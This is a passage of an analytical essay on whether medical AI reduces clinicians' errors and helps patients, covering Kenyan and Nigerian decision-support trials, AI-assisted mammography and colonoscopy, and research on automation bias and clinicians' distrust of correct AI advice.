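Human readers' errors aren't independent either, because some cancers are hard for everyone to see. Suppose each reader misses 2.5% of the easy cancers, which make up 80% of the total, and 40% of the hard ones. Each reader then misses 10% overall. Even if two readers never confer, they will both miss the same cancer about 3.3% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Replacing one of two radiologists with an AI could therefore make double reading safer, if the AI tends to miss different cancers.

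Using a different company's AI as the second reader helps less than it might seem, because different models can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two of the five largest groups of errors in Fox and colleagues' study, invented identities and faulty allergy or medication lists, appeared in all three scribes. A single AI model did all the initial searching in that study, so any error it consistently overlooked would be missing from the count.

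Shared failure also changes how harm is distributed. If 1,000 doctors each have a different blind spot, a patient harmed by one might be saved by seeing another. If all 1,000 rely on the same model, a patient whose disease it misses may get the same wrong answer from all of them. But a developer who finds the fault can fix it for every doctor at once, which nobody can do for 1,000 separate blind spots. Whether sharing a model is better overall depends largely on how quickly someone notices its faults.

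### Is a machine's error still human error?

Human error, as defined here, is an action or judgement by a person, so it doesn't include an AI scribe adding a nonexistent allergy to a note. But people trained the scribe, sold it, bought it and signed the note, so one could argue that every machine error is indirectly a human error.

Some errors in automated care can be traced to an earlier human decision. In Pittsburgh, people chose or accepted a system that couldn't take orders for a child who was still on the way to the hospital. James Reason would call this a latent condition, and a better decision would have avoided it. But suppose a company honestly tests an AI that misses 2% of cancers, and a hospital uses it because its doctors miss 4%. If the AI then misses a patient's cancer, nobody has necessarily done anything wrong. Blaming the developer because this patient came to harm would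 be outcome bias.

Whether automation can meet the literal goal of no human error depends on whether machine errors count as human. If they all do, automation can't meet the goal unless the machines are perfect. If none do, a hospital could meet it by replacing all its staff with machines, even if patients came to more harm.

It also affects who gets blamed. The cardiologists write that the clinician "remains fully responsible for what is signed". CP24 (2026) reports that Ontario's procurement minister, Stephen Crawford, defended the province's scribes by saying that doctors make the final decisions. The auditor found, however, that nothing required users to confirm they had checked the notes. Under such rules, an error that began in the software can be recorded as a doctor's failure to correct it. Recorded human error could then rise after a hospital automates its notes, and managers might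 retrain the doctors instead of fixing the software.

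## Does catching clinicians' errors make patients better off?

When software checks a clinician's work, the clinician can still catch problems that originate elsewhere. In the hypothetical clinic described earlier, such a check reduced failures from 60 to 50. But every error in that example counted as a failure, and many real errors do no harm. Whether patients benefit depends on which errors the software prevents and what they would have caused.

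### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. In early 2025 Penda gave some of these officers AI Consult, software that uses an LLM to check their notes during the visit.

The model reviews the record each time the officer finishes part of it, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means the model has found no problem. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert pops up for a more dangerous problem, and the officer must acknowledge it before going on but doesn't have to change the plan.

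*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), the Nairobi study that Topol cites, covers 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda randomly chose half the officers at each clinic to have the tool. For the others, the model ran silently so the researchers could see what it would have flagged.

To count errors, 108 doctors read the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had used AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Over the study's main seven weeks, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

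The doctors often disagreed about which visits contained an error, with kappa scores of only 0.22 to 0.29. Random disagreement affects both groups and tends to make a real difference harder to detect, so it doesn't explain the result.

A bigger problem is that the doctors judged the notes without seeing the patients. AI Consult prompted officers to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 for colleagues without it. Errors of history-taking fell the most, by 32%, but an officer could improve that score just by writing down the answer to a question that colleagues also asked but didn't record. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, selected the doctors and helped with the analysis.

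Penda called patients eight days after their visits. Among those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't respond.

### A trial that measured patients' health

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool in a randomised trial whose main outcome was treatment failure (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

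Researchers telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A treatment failure meant that the patient had come back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event. Safety events included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions as well as deaths, so even treatment failure was partly a count of errors. Two family doctors judged each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used AI.

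Treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than in the other group (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). But after adjusting for the clinic and officer each patient saw, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77).

The two figures can point in opposite directions because the patients seen with AI and those seen without it were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, the group with a larger share of its patients there will tend to have more failures even if the AI has no effect.

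| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

Patients do better with AI at each clinic, but AI looks harmful in the combined totals. Something like this probably happened in Nairobi, although a few officers with unusually many failures could have had a similar effect.

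The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or slight harm. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Their estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than 14 separate results because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

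### Why there was no clear benefit

The trial was too small to detect the effect that the 2025 study suggests. Suppose that every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and that the errors AI Consult prevented were as dangerous as the rest. Preventing 13% of the errors would then prevent 13% of the failures, reducing the rate from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall from 20 to 10.

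Under the trial's assumptions about clustering, a study would need roughly 130,000 patients to detect a 13% fall. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, put the number needed to detect a meaningful difference at 139,000.

Many of the patients would also have recovered whatever the officer did. A researcher quoted by the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre made this point, explaining that much of primary care deals with common illnesses that get better by themselves. The 2025 study fits this explanation, because the doctors found treatment errors in more than half the visits without AI, but few of the patients reached by telephone were still unwell. Some of the errors were omissions, such as not giving advice about follow-up, which may matter little to someone with a cold.

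Two weeks may be too short to see the benefit of the most valuable catches. NPR describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The officer thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a sign of a congenital heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She says he would have gone home without the alert. He might well have seemed fine 14 days later.

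Better prescribing can make some outcomes look worse. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients may have been more satisfied when they got the drugs they wanted. A clinician who rightly refuses antibiotics could therefore see more patients go to another clinic and report that the first visit didn't help.

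### Better notes or better care?

The AI may also have improved patients' records more than their care. In the Kenyan trial, a panel of family doctors rated 2,000 records, and the odds of a better rating for diagnosis or treatment were about 70% higher with AI. But the researchers found no clear change in most of the specific decisions they checked. For example, officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with AI and 79% without it, and newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed with AI and 5.5% of those assessed without it.

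Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed modest improvements. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, while the AI cost 4 cents. The drop suggests officers changed some of the care they gave, as well as what they wrote.

The best evidence on this question comes from *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading an LLM's comments. A doctor at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, then judged both of the health worker's plans without being told which was which.

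The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and nearly always said that the AI had helped. But the doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

For 59 patients, academic doctors also judged the plans from written records. They found errors in 63% of the original plans and 48% of the revised ones. Doctors who had examined the same patients found errors in 93% and 90%. The researchers had picked cases in which the first doctor saw serious harm or a large change between the plans, so these rates don't apply to patients in general. But the comparison shows how much the apparent benefit can depend on whether the reviewer has met the patient.

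The academic doctors may have been right. They had more training, and much of the disagreement was about high blood pressure, which the AI had prompted health workers to address. They may have better understood its long-term risks. Or the clinic's doctors may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep up the treatment.

Laboratory tests, a more objective check, gave little evidence that the AI helped. The revised plans added 27 tests for anaemia, of which one was positive, and avoided 30 malaria tests that would have been negative. Overall, the AI didn't significantly improve how well treatment matched the test results for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections.

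### Ignored alerts and an older model

An alert can help a patient only if the clinician acts on it. In the first month of the 2025 study, officers who could see the red alerts left nearly as many unresolved as officers who couldn't, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached the officers, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as "peer champions" and told each officer how they compared with others. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group without AI, and the larger reductions in errors followed.

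The trial's researchers added no incentives or enforcement, because they wanted to see how the tool worked in routine care. Their panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice attached to red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in only 28% of cases. Patients therefore probably missed some of the possible benefit because uptake was poor.

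Both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, which Penda chose partly because it responded quickly. Today's models are much more capable and might spot dangerous errors that GPT-4o missed. But a better model wouldn't by itself make officers follow its advice, and it couldn't improve the outcome of a cold that would clear up anyway.

The small number of failures is the most certain of these explanations, because it would have limited what the trial could show even if every officer had followed every good alert. It also makes the trial poor evidence that AI Consult doesn't work. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, but a modest benefit could still be well worth having from a tool that costs 4 cents a patient.

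### Breast screening

Researchers have come closer to showing a benefit for patients in breast screening, where they study one main kind of error and can check two years later how many cancers the screening missed. MASAI, the Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women mentioned earlier, compared the usual reading by two radiologists with reading in which radiologists shared the work with AI.

The software first estimated each woman's risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings, according to Sánchez. False alarms were about equally common in both groups.

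Finding more cancers at screening isn't necessarily good for patients, since some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. These tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). They designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) calls this a 12% reduction, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

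The number of interval cancers couldn't have fallen far. ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram. The group without AI had 93, so about 19 to 28 may have been visible. The AI group had 82, which is 11 fewer and about what we would expect if the AI had caught roughly half of the visible ones. Most of the other interval cancers did harm without anyone making an error, because the previous scan showed nothing for a radiologist to miss.

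Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76. If all 76 additional cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. Chance may account for part of the gap, but most of the additional cancers would probably have appeared later or not at all. Early treatment may have helped the women whose cancers would have appeared later, but the women whose cancers would never have appeared had treatment they didn't need.

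The trial's results don't distinguish between these women, because the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Encouragingly, the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were large (38 against 48) or of more aggressive types (43 against 59), although Gommers and colleagues report these comparisons only descriptively.

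The results come from one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, and at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Even with these limits, a screening programme benefits if it can replace much of its double reading with single reading without missing more cancers, because its radiologists can spend the time saved on other patients.

### Colonoscopy

Computer-aided colonoscopy has also reduced one kind of error, missed adenomas. In an early Italian trial by Repici and colleagues, six experienced doctors examined 685 patients with or without software that marked possible growths on the screen (NEJM Journal Watch). The adenoma detection rate was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without. Sánchez notes that the gain was mostly in small adenomas.

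Later studies of ordinary practice generally did not find the same benefit. The largest recent test is *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), which covers more than 334,000 examinations at American veterans' hospitals. The researchers randomly chose 42 sites to receive the software early and compared them with 97 others.

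The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a difference of 4.9 percentage points. That is about a third of the gain in the Italian trial. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 22% higher. Doctors were already finding adenomas in about half of patients, so this raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by only about a tenth.

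It's unclear how many cancers this will prevent. The Californian research linked higher detection rates to fewer later cancers, but it compared doctors who worked without this software. The software could raise a doctor's detection rate without making the doctor better at removing growths.

The veterans' doctors also started with average detection rates far above 26%, the level beyond which the Polish study found no link between a doctor's improvement and fewer cancers. Dominitz and colleagues found similar gains among doctors with high and low starting rates. Much of the extra detection may therefore have come from doctors whose improvement prevents the least cancer.

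*AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News) reports that the researchers had no data on the size of the growths and found no significant difference in the number of cancers detected. Jason Dominitz, the study's first author, points to other research in which the software helped doctors find more advanced growths too. The veterans' health service has since decided to buy the software for all its hospitals. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that a large European trial is measuring the effect on bowel cancer and deaths.

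### What an error count leaves out

Of these three uses of AI, breast screening has the best evidence that fewer errors mean better outcomes, though nobody has yet shown that fewer women die. In colonoscopy, patients of doctors who miss many adenomas probably benefit, but this conclusion rests on research about doctors working without the software. In primary care, researchers looked directly for a benefit and couldn't establish one.

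Counting the errors a program prevents can't establish whether patients are better off, because the count gives every error the same weight. One program might prevent 100 errors, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously harming someone, while another prevents a single error with a 1 in 2 chance. The first would prevent 100 times as many errors but only 0.1 serious injuries on average, compared with 0.5 for the second.

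Researchers could better estimate whether patients benefit by weighting each error by its likely harm. Abaluck and colleagues tried this by asking doctors to estimate how much healthy life a patient would lose under each plan. The average estimated loss was slightly lower with AI, but the uncertainty was far larger than the difference. The AI seemed to reduce the share of plans with the very worst expected losses from 2.9% to 2.0%, although the evidence for this was weak. If that result holds up, most patients would gain nothing from the AI and a few would gain a great deal, so only a very large trial could detect the benefit.

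Even a serious error can leave a patient no worse off. In one of the Nigerian cases, the AI told a health worker to wait for a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The health worker misunderstood, deleted the test from the plan and left the malaria drug in. A reviewer would call that an error, but the patient did have malaria, so the plan would still have provided treatment.

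## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers often ignored good advice. Clinicians can also accept bad advice, which may lead them to make errors they wouldn't have made alone. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking the evidence. Expecting clinicians to protect patients from faulty AI assumes that this bias is fairly weak.

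*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from this bias. Clinicians make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

One study tested whether medical students would overlook a dangerous drug when software failed to flag it, and whether they would trust a false warning. The 120 students, all in Australia and near the end of their degrees, each prescribed drugs for nine invented patients. Every patient's list of drugs included one that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the software flagged the dangerous drug. For another three, it failed to flag the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead. For the last three, it checked nothing.

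| Software | Students missed the dangerous drug | Students withheld the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The researchers had warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to check a drug reference, which they could open from the prescribing screen. Most students still went along with the false alarms. Some may have missed the dangerous drug because they thought, after seeing the false alarm, that they had already found the problem.

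The software could still be useful despite these results. If students behaved the same way however often it failed, they would miss fewer dangerous drugs with the software than without it, as long as it failed for less than about 59% of patients. But they would withhold more safe drugs than without it if false alarms affected more than about 4% of patients.

### Why people accept wrong advice

Much of the early research was on pilots and industrial plant operators. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that people monitor a machine less well when other tasks compete for their attention. A nurse who has to watch an infusion pump while preparing another patient's drugs is in this position.

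Divided attention can't fully explain automation bias. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, only six of them in health care, and also found the bias in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis in which the machine's answer was hard to check. They suggest that the mental effort of checking matters. The prescribing experiment doesn't fit this very well, because neither interruptions nor longer, more complicated cases changed the students' bias. Some people also look at all the evidence they need and still accept the wrong answer, which Lyell and colleagues call "looking but not seeing".

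Clinicians may also miss errors because they have learned to trust the system. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. This bias is reportedly strongest when the system advises that a case is normal. People also tend to believe that technology analyses information better than they can, according to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*.

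Clinicians are sometimes right to believe that an AI's answer is more likely to be correct than their own. If an AI reads 98% of scans correctly and a radiologist reads 90% correctly, a radiologist who disagrees with it and has no further information should usually defer. She will accept some wrong answers, but deferring is still sensible. How often clinicians accept wrong advice therefore can't alone show whether they trust the AI too much, because that also depends on how often the AI is right and how easily they could have checked its answers.

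### Wrong suggestions on scans

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment in radiology. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks, with suggestions they were told came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones.

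The radiologists had some reason to trust the suggestions. An AI that is wrong on 30% of scans has only about a 3% chance of getting ten in a row right, so the ten correct suggestions in the practice round made it look much more reliable than it was. Diagnostic Imaging notes that nobody read the scans without suggestions. Some of the wrong ratings may have been mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway.

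In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested readers with and without a commercial AI, using real mistakes it had made. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But on 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% with AI, up from 21% without it.

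AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI. The AI had marked three areas, with suspicion scores of 10% to 35%, and the readers may have found the low scores reassuring.

Alternatively, the readers may have been more reluctant to call anything suspicious the second time, which would make them miss more cancers and clear more normal scans. Nobody read the mammograms twice without AI, so it's hard to rule this out.

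Eye-tracking cameras recorded where the readers looked. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane argues from these recordings that readers missed the cancers because they looked less closely when the AI had marked nothing. However, their gaze settled on a spot 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. This 6% difference seems too small to explain why detection nearly halved, unless the few lost glances would have landed on the tumour.

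Experience may protect against false alarms better than against omissions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Of the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. These percentages come from only 30 readings per group, but they fit the British results, in which readers dismissed false marks and missed unmarked cancers. An expert can examine and reject a false mark, but nothing on the screen prompts a second look when the AI misses a cancer.

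### Advice from language models

A language model can argue fluently for a wrong diagnosis, unlike software that only marks a scan. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether training protects doctors from being misled in this way. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

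Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% of the time with flawed advice. On a broader score, the averages were 84.9% and 73.3%. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), explains that this score also gives points for citing evidence for and against each diagnosis and for proposing sensible next steps.

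These averages include the three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three, and all six were equally hard, the errors cut diagnostic accuracy on those three from about 90% to about 62%. So the errors still misled trained physicians, though they got most of the flawed cases right. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians would have done better alone than with advice that was wrong half the time. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped.

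Doctors might catch more of an AI's errors if it explained its reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats, with its mistakes left in.

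| Format of the advice | Model's accuracy | Radiologists agreed when it was right | Radiologists agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with reasons | 65% (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the explanation itself was correct. Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were right 12 percentage points more often than those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to trust the model, while a list of five diagnoses may have discouraged them from considering others.

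This may be true, but the model was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, and these cases differed somewhat between formats. A radiologist who independently made the same mistake as the model also counted as agreeing with it. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the other formats remained after adjusting for the model's accuracy. It disappeared in an analysis limited to cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, although this left out the cases where the format could have mattered most.

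A model's written reasoning may also differ from how it reached its answer, so checking the steps doesn't necessarily check the diagnosis. However, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which experienced physicians' accuracy held steady when an AI gave convincing reasons for a wrong diagnosis, although medical students were more likely to defer.

### When patients' results contradict the AI

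In these experiments, clinicians had to notice an error immediately. In practice they also see what happens to their patients, so they could learn from experience that an AI is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 people who said they were physicians.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. They decided whether to give each patient the drug, then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

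The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The right answer for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but the physicians' average ratings were 70 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other. The correct effectiveness rating was zero, but they rated it at 68 and 47.

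The evidence was less obvious to the physicians than these figures suggest. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With groups this small, about a third of physicians would have seen the two recovery rates differ by more than 14 percentage points by chance. The physicians also knew nothing else about the disease or the drug. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable in the circumstances, but think the physicians' ratings should have followed the recoveries more closely.

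It's also unclear how much the AI mattered, since the physicians might have trusted any official-looking label. The researchers had found the same pattern in 2025 among ordinary internet users who weren't told the labels came from an AI. The physicians' attitudes to AI also didn't predict how often they gave the drug.

The experiments do show why physicians may not learn from experience that an AI is wrong. When they follow its advice, they see less of the evidence that would reveal the error. In the second experiment, a typical physician left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so she had little chance to notice that such patients recovered just as often without the drug.

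### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians can also trust an AI too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion, the opposite of automation bias. When a clinician rejects a correct AI output, the result is a false override.

In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) studied 372 Danish family doctors. The doctors estimated how likely invented patients were to have a urinary tract infection, then saw a test result and estimated again. The researchers told about half the doctors that the result came from a dipstick, the usual quick urine test, and told the others that it came from an AI. They told both groups that the test was positive for 80% of infected patients and negative for 60% of uninfected ones.

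The doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third effectively ignored the AI. Those who ignored it practised and prescribed much like the others, but worked in clinics that used less technology. Many doctors said they didn't understand how the tool turned data into a diagnosis.

A negative result on this test deserves more weight than a positive one. If a doctor thinks the chance of infection is 50%, a positive result should raise that estimate to 67%, and a negative result should lower it to 25%. Doctors accounted for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI. They gave negative AI results too little weight, so they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick result.

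Some caution towards the AI could have been justified, because the tool used the patient's medical history and the doctor had already seen part of it. But the doctors didn't consistently avoid counting information twice. In another part of the study, they treated the dipstick result as new evidence even after the researchers told them that the AI had already taken it into account. If the chance of infection starts at 50%, a positive AI result raises it to 67%, and a positive dipstick that the AI has already used should leave it there. A doctor who counts both would put it at 80%.

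Participants in the other experiments also made false overrides. Lyell and colleagues found that students overrode correct alerts for 8.3% of patients. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists disagreed with 6% to 25% of the model's correct diagnoses, depending on the format and quality of its explanation. The clinical officers in Nairobi also overrode correct advice when treating real patients.

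Automation bias gets more attention than the opposite error, in which doctors ignore correct AI advice, perhaps because it makes a better story. But a missed infection harms the patient in either case. Teaching clinicians to distrust AI could lead them to reject more correct advice along with the wrong advice. Researchers who test remedies, such as the nudges in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, therefore also need to measure whether clinicians still follow correct advice.

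### From planted errors to real patients

The experiments with planted errors are good evidence that wrong advice can change clinicians' decisions, but poor evidence of how often this harms patients. The advice was wrong for 30% of the mammograms in the main part of the study by Dratsch and colleagues, and for half the cases in one group of the Pakistani trial. A hospital would probably stop using software that failed so often. Noticing several mistakes may also have made some participants suspicious, in which case clinicians in ordinary practice might catch a smaller share of the errors.

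The lack of real stakes probably has the opposite effect. The Australian students were told to act as if they were treating real patients, but their only reward was two cinema vouchers and a certificate. A doctor who could kill someone with a wrong prescription has more reason to open the drug reference. She can also examine the patient and order another test, and a colleague or a later result may reveal the mistake before it does harm.

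To estimate the harm roughly, we need to know how often the AI is wrong, how often clinicians accept its errors, and how often nobody catches the accepted errors later. If these rates were 2%, 50% and 40%, uncorrected errors would affect 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4% of patients. Most of the experiments estimate only how often clinicians accept errors, and they do so under artificial conditions. Sánchez therefore grades the evidence that AI's errors mislead clinicians as a "signal", which ranks below a demonstrated effect.

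Evidence from real care is scarce, partly because medical records show what a doctor decided with the AI but not what the same doctor would have decided without it. Some of the most direct evidence comes from machines that interpret electrocardiograms, tracings of the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of cases in which a machine falsely diagnosed atrial fibrillation. Clinicians evidently caught most of these errors, but they accepted the false diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

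The evidence from breast screening is more mixed. Pesapane points out that American hospitals widely adopted an older generation of detection software, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. Automation bias may explain this, but so could poor software or radiologists ignoring its marks. In a newer study from Milan, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases.

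The Swedish MASAI trial, which tested modern software with real patients, is more reassuring. Interval cancers didn't rise, as they should have if radiologists had overlooked many cancers because the AI didn't mark them. Automation bias may still have delayed diagnosis for some women, but the AI's help with other cancers must have roughly made up for it.

This is plausible even if the bias is strong. If an AI misses 10% of cancers, and radiologists' detection of those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in the British experiment, the programme misses about 3 more of every 100 cancers. The AI would offset that loss by raising detection of the other 90% by about 4 percentage points.

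Researchers could measure automation bias in real care by copying part of Penda's study design, in which the AI also assessed patients whose clinical officers couldn't see its advice. In cases where the AI was wrong, researchers could compare how often officers made the same mistake with and without seeing its output.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

As AI improves, clinicians will have fewer errors to catch, but if Bainbridge was right about vigilance, they will also catch a smaller share of them. People searching for something also miss it more often when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that this matters in breast screening, where about 0.4% of women have cancer. A clinician checking a very accurate AI has a similar problem, because almost every output is correct.

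Finding each error also takes longer as errors become rarer. Suppose a doctor needs two minutes to check an output properly. If one output in ten is wrong, she finds an error for every 20 minutes of checking. If one in 1,000 is wrong, she needs more than 33 hours, and a busy doctor will probably stop long before that.

A clinician's own experience is a poor guide to when it's safe to stop checking the AI's answers. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time, about 37% of the doctors using it would see no error in their first 100 cases.

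Patients can still be better off with a more accurate AI, even if clinicians catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and clinicians catch 60% of its errors, which leaves errors uncorrected in 4% of cases. A better AI is wrong in 1% of cases, and clinicians who have learned to trust it catch only 20% of its errors, which leaves 0.8% uncorrected. Even if they caught none, the figure would be 1%.

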